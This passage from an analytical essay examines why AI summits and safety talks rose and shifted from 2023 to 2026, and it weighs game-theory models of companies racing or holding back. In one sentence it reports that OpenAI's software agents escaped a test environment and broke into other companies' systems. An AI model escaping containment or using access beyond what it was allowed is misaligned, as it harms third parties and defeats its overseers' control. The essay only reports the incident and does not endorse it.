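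The talks depended more on timing because they needed a willing host. If everything had happened four months later, Sunak could have held his summit in March 2024, with Biden still in the White House. A year's delay would have moved it to November 2024, after Sunak had lost office and in the month Trump won the election. Britain might still have held a summit, but the American delegation would have represented a government with ten weeks left in office.

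A later launch could also have alarmed governments more quickly after it. If ChatGPT had launched in March 2023, people would have seen a popular chatbot and the much stronger GPT-4 on the same day, and the pause letter might have followed within a week or two. Heads of government would then have reacted in less than the five months they took. The chip controls and the first draft of the AI Act would have been the same, since both came before ChatGPT.

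### The turn of 2025

The summits' change of direction in 2025 fits poorly with the idea that governments talk because talking has few consequences for them. The Paris statement was not binding, yet Britain and the United States would not sign it. Even a weak statement evidently has consequences for a government that dislikes it or expects critics to quote it later. CSET made a similar point when it listed votes in multilateral bodies among the ways governments can limit their own later choices.

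The events of 2025 support the explanation that emphasizes the role of hosts. France chose to hold a summit about action and India one about impact, and the declarations changed accordingly. Many of the same advocates were still available, but they no longer had a host who wanted to hear their message. They included Bengio, who had helped write a memo urging governments to keep the most dangerous models on the agenda.

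Another explanation is incentives. States that are nearly level have the strongest reason to race, and DeepSeek's R1 suggested that China was close behind. Trump's administration did talk more about winning, but the revocation of Biden's order fulfilled an earlier party promise and wasn't a response to R1. R1 also shows how news about AI can work against safety talks. Politicians took it in January 2025 as a warning about a competitor, although in 2023 they had taken a surprisingly good model as a warning about the technology.

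### The alarms of 2026

Companies' calls for restraint are consistent with the view that profit makes them race. In the invented example, each firm earns 50 if both are careful and 30 if both are fast, so both would welcome a rule that bound them equally but would keep racing until they got one.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one laboratory from slowing down alone (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its software agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into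 the systems of at least two other companies.

OpenAI's lobbying is harder to explain by the fear of slowing down while competitors don't. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of calling for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Such audits would presumably have applied to OpenAI's American competitors too, so that fear is a poor excuse for opposing them.

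OpenAI's pauses present the opposite puzzle, because a firm in the example always earns more by being fast. One answer is that OpenAI bore an unusually large share of this harm, since a company whose agents break into other firms' computers may face lawsuits and lose customers. OpenAI also gave up less than the word "pause" suggests. On 29 September, while it was still not training its most capable models, it presented a range of new products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

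Economists disagree about whether greater danger makes companies slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, either racing or holding back is possible in a middle range, and only holding back is stable if the risk is high enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the same three ranges for a simple game in which an unsafe player may lose everything. Both players take the risk if it is below about 52%, either outcome is possible up to about 92%, and above that both play safe.

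*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. If a catastrophe would hurt all firms equally whichever of them caused it, the harm to a firm is the same whether it goes first or waits, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision. The two models differ on whether waiting makes a firm safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research catches up when the leading firm pauses, and everyone's risk falls, whereas in the other model a rival takes the same risk in its place. Anthropic's conditional slowdown makes sense if Amodei believed that the company could reduce the risk while it was ahead but not once a rival had overtaken it. Fudenberg and Koh add that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. This is a practical problem in AI, where the best models are often unreleased.

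The petitioners got much less from the White House than they had wanted. As in 2023, advocates got the part of their plan that suited the host. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster, although the audits could make development somewhat safer.

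The government's reaction to Mythos is good evidence that information matters. About five weeks after Anthropic described what the model could do, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, following two years without any. The news this time was about danger from the start, and officials did not need an open letter to interpret it. They also quickly used binding powers under an existing law, as Italy's regulator had done in 2023. The export directive took two of Anthropic's newer models off the market in June, three months before American and Chinese officials met.

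### What one case cannot establish

Competition, new information, eager advocates and a willing British prime minister were all present in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate without knowing how the year would have gone if one had been missing. It helps a little to compare Google before and after ChatGPT's launch, Britain in March and in June, and London with Brussels, because each comparison holds some conditions fairly steady while others change. These comparisons can rule out some strong claims, such as the claim that governments began to compete over AI because of ChatGPT, but they don't show how much each cause contributed to the race or the talks.

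The events of 2025 and 2026 are not independent tests of the five explanations either, because many of the same people took part and had learned from 2023. Altman knew what had become of the pause letter when he asked for a slower pace, and Chinese officials had already seen one round of talks produce nothing. Anyone judging the explanations today also knows what happened, which makes it easy to adjust an explanation until it fits.

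Motives are particularly hard to establish. A company that believed in the danger might sign the same appeal as one that wanted to hold back its competitors. Bessent's proposal for incident alerts could reflect fear of an accident, a wish to learn more about Chinese models, or both.

One case also cannot show whether the next surprising technology would have the same effects. ChatGPT was free to try, useful to office workers and slow to cause visible harm. A system that did great damage in its first week might lead governments to act before companies had time to copy it.
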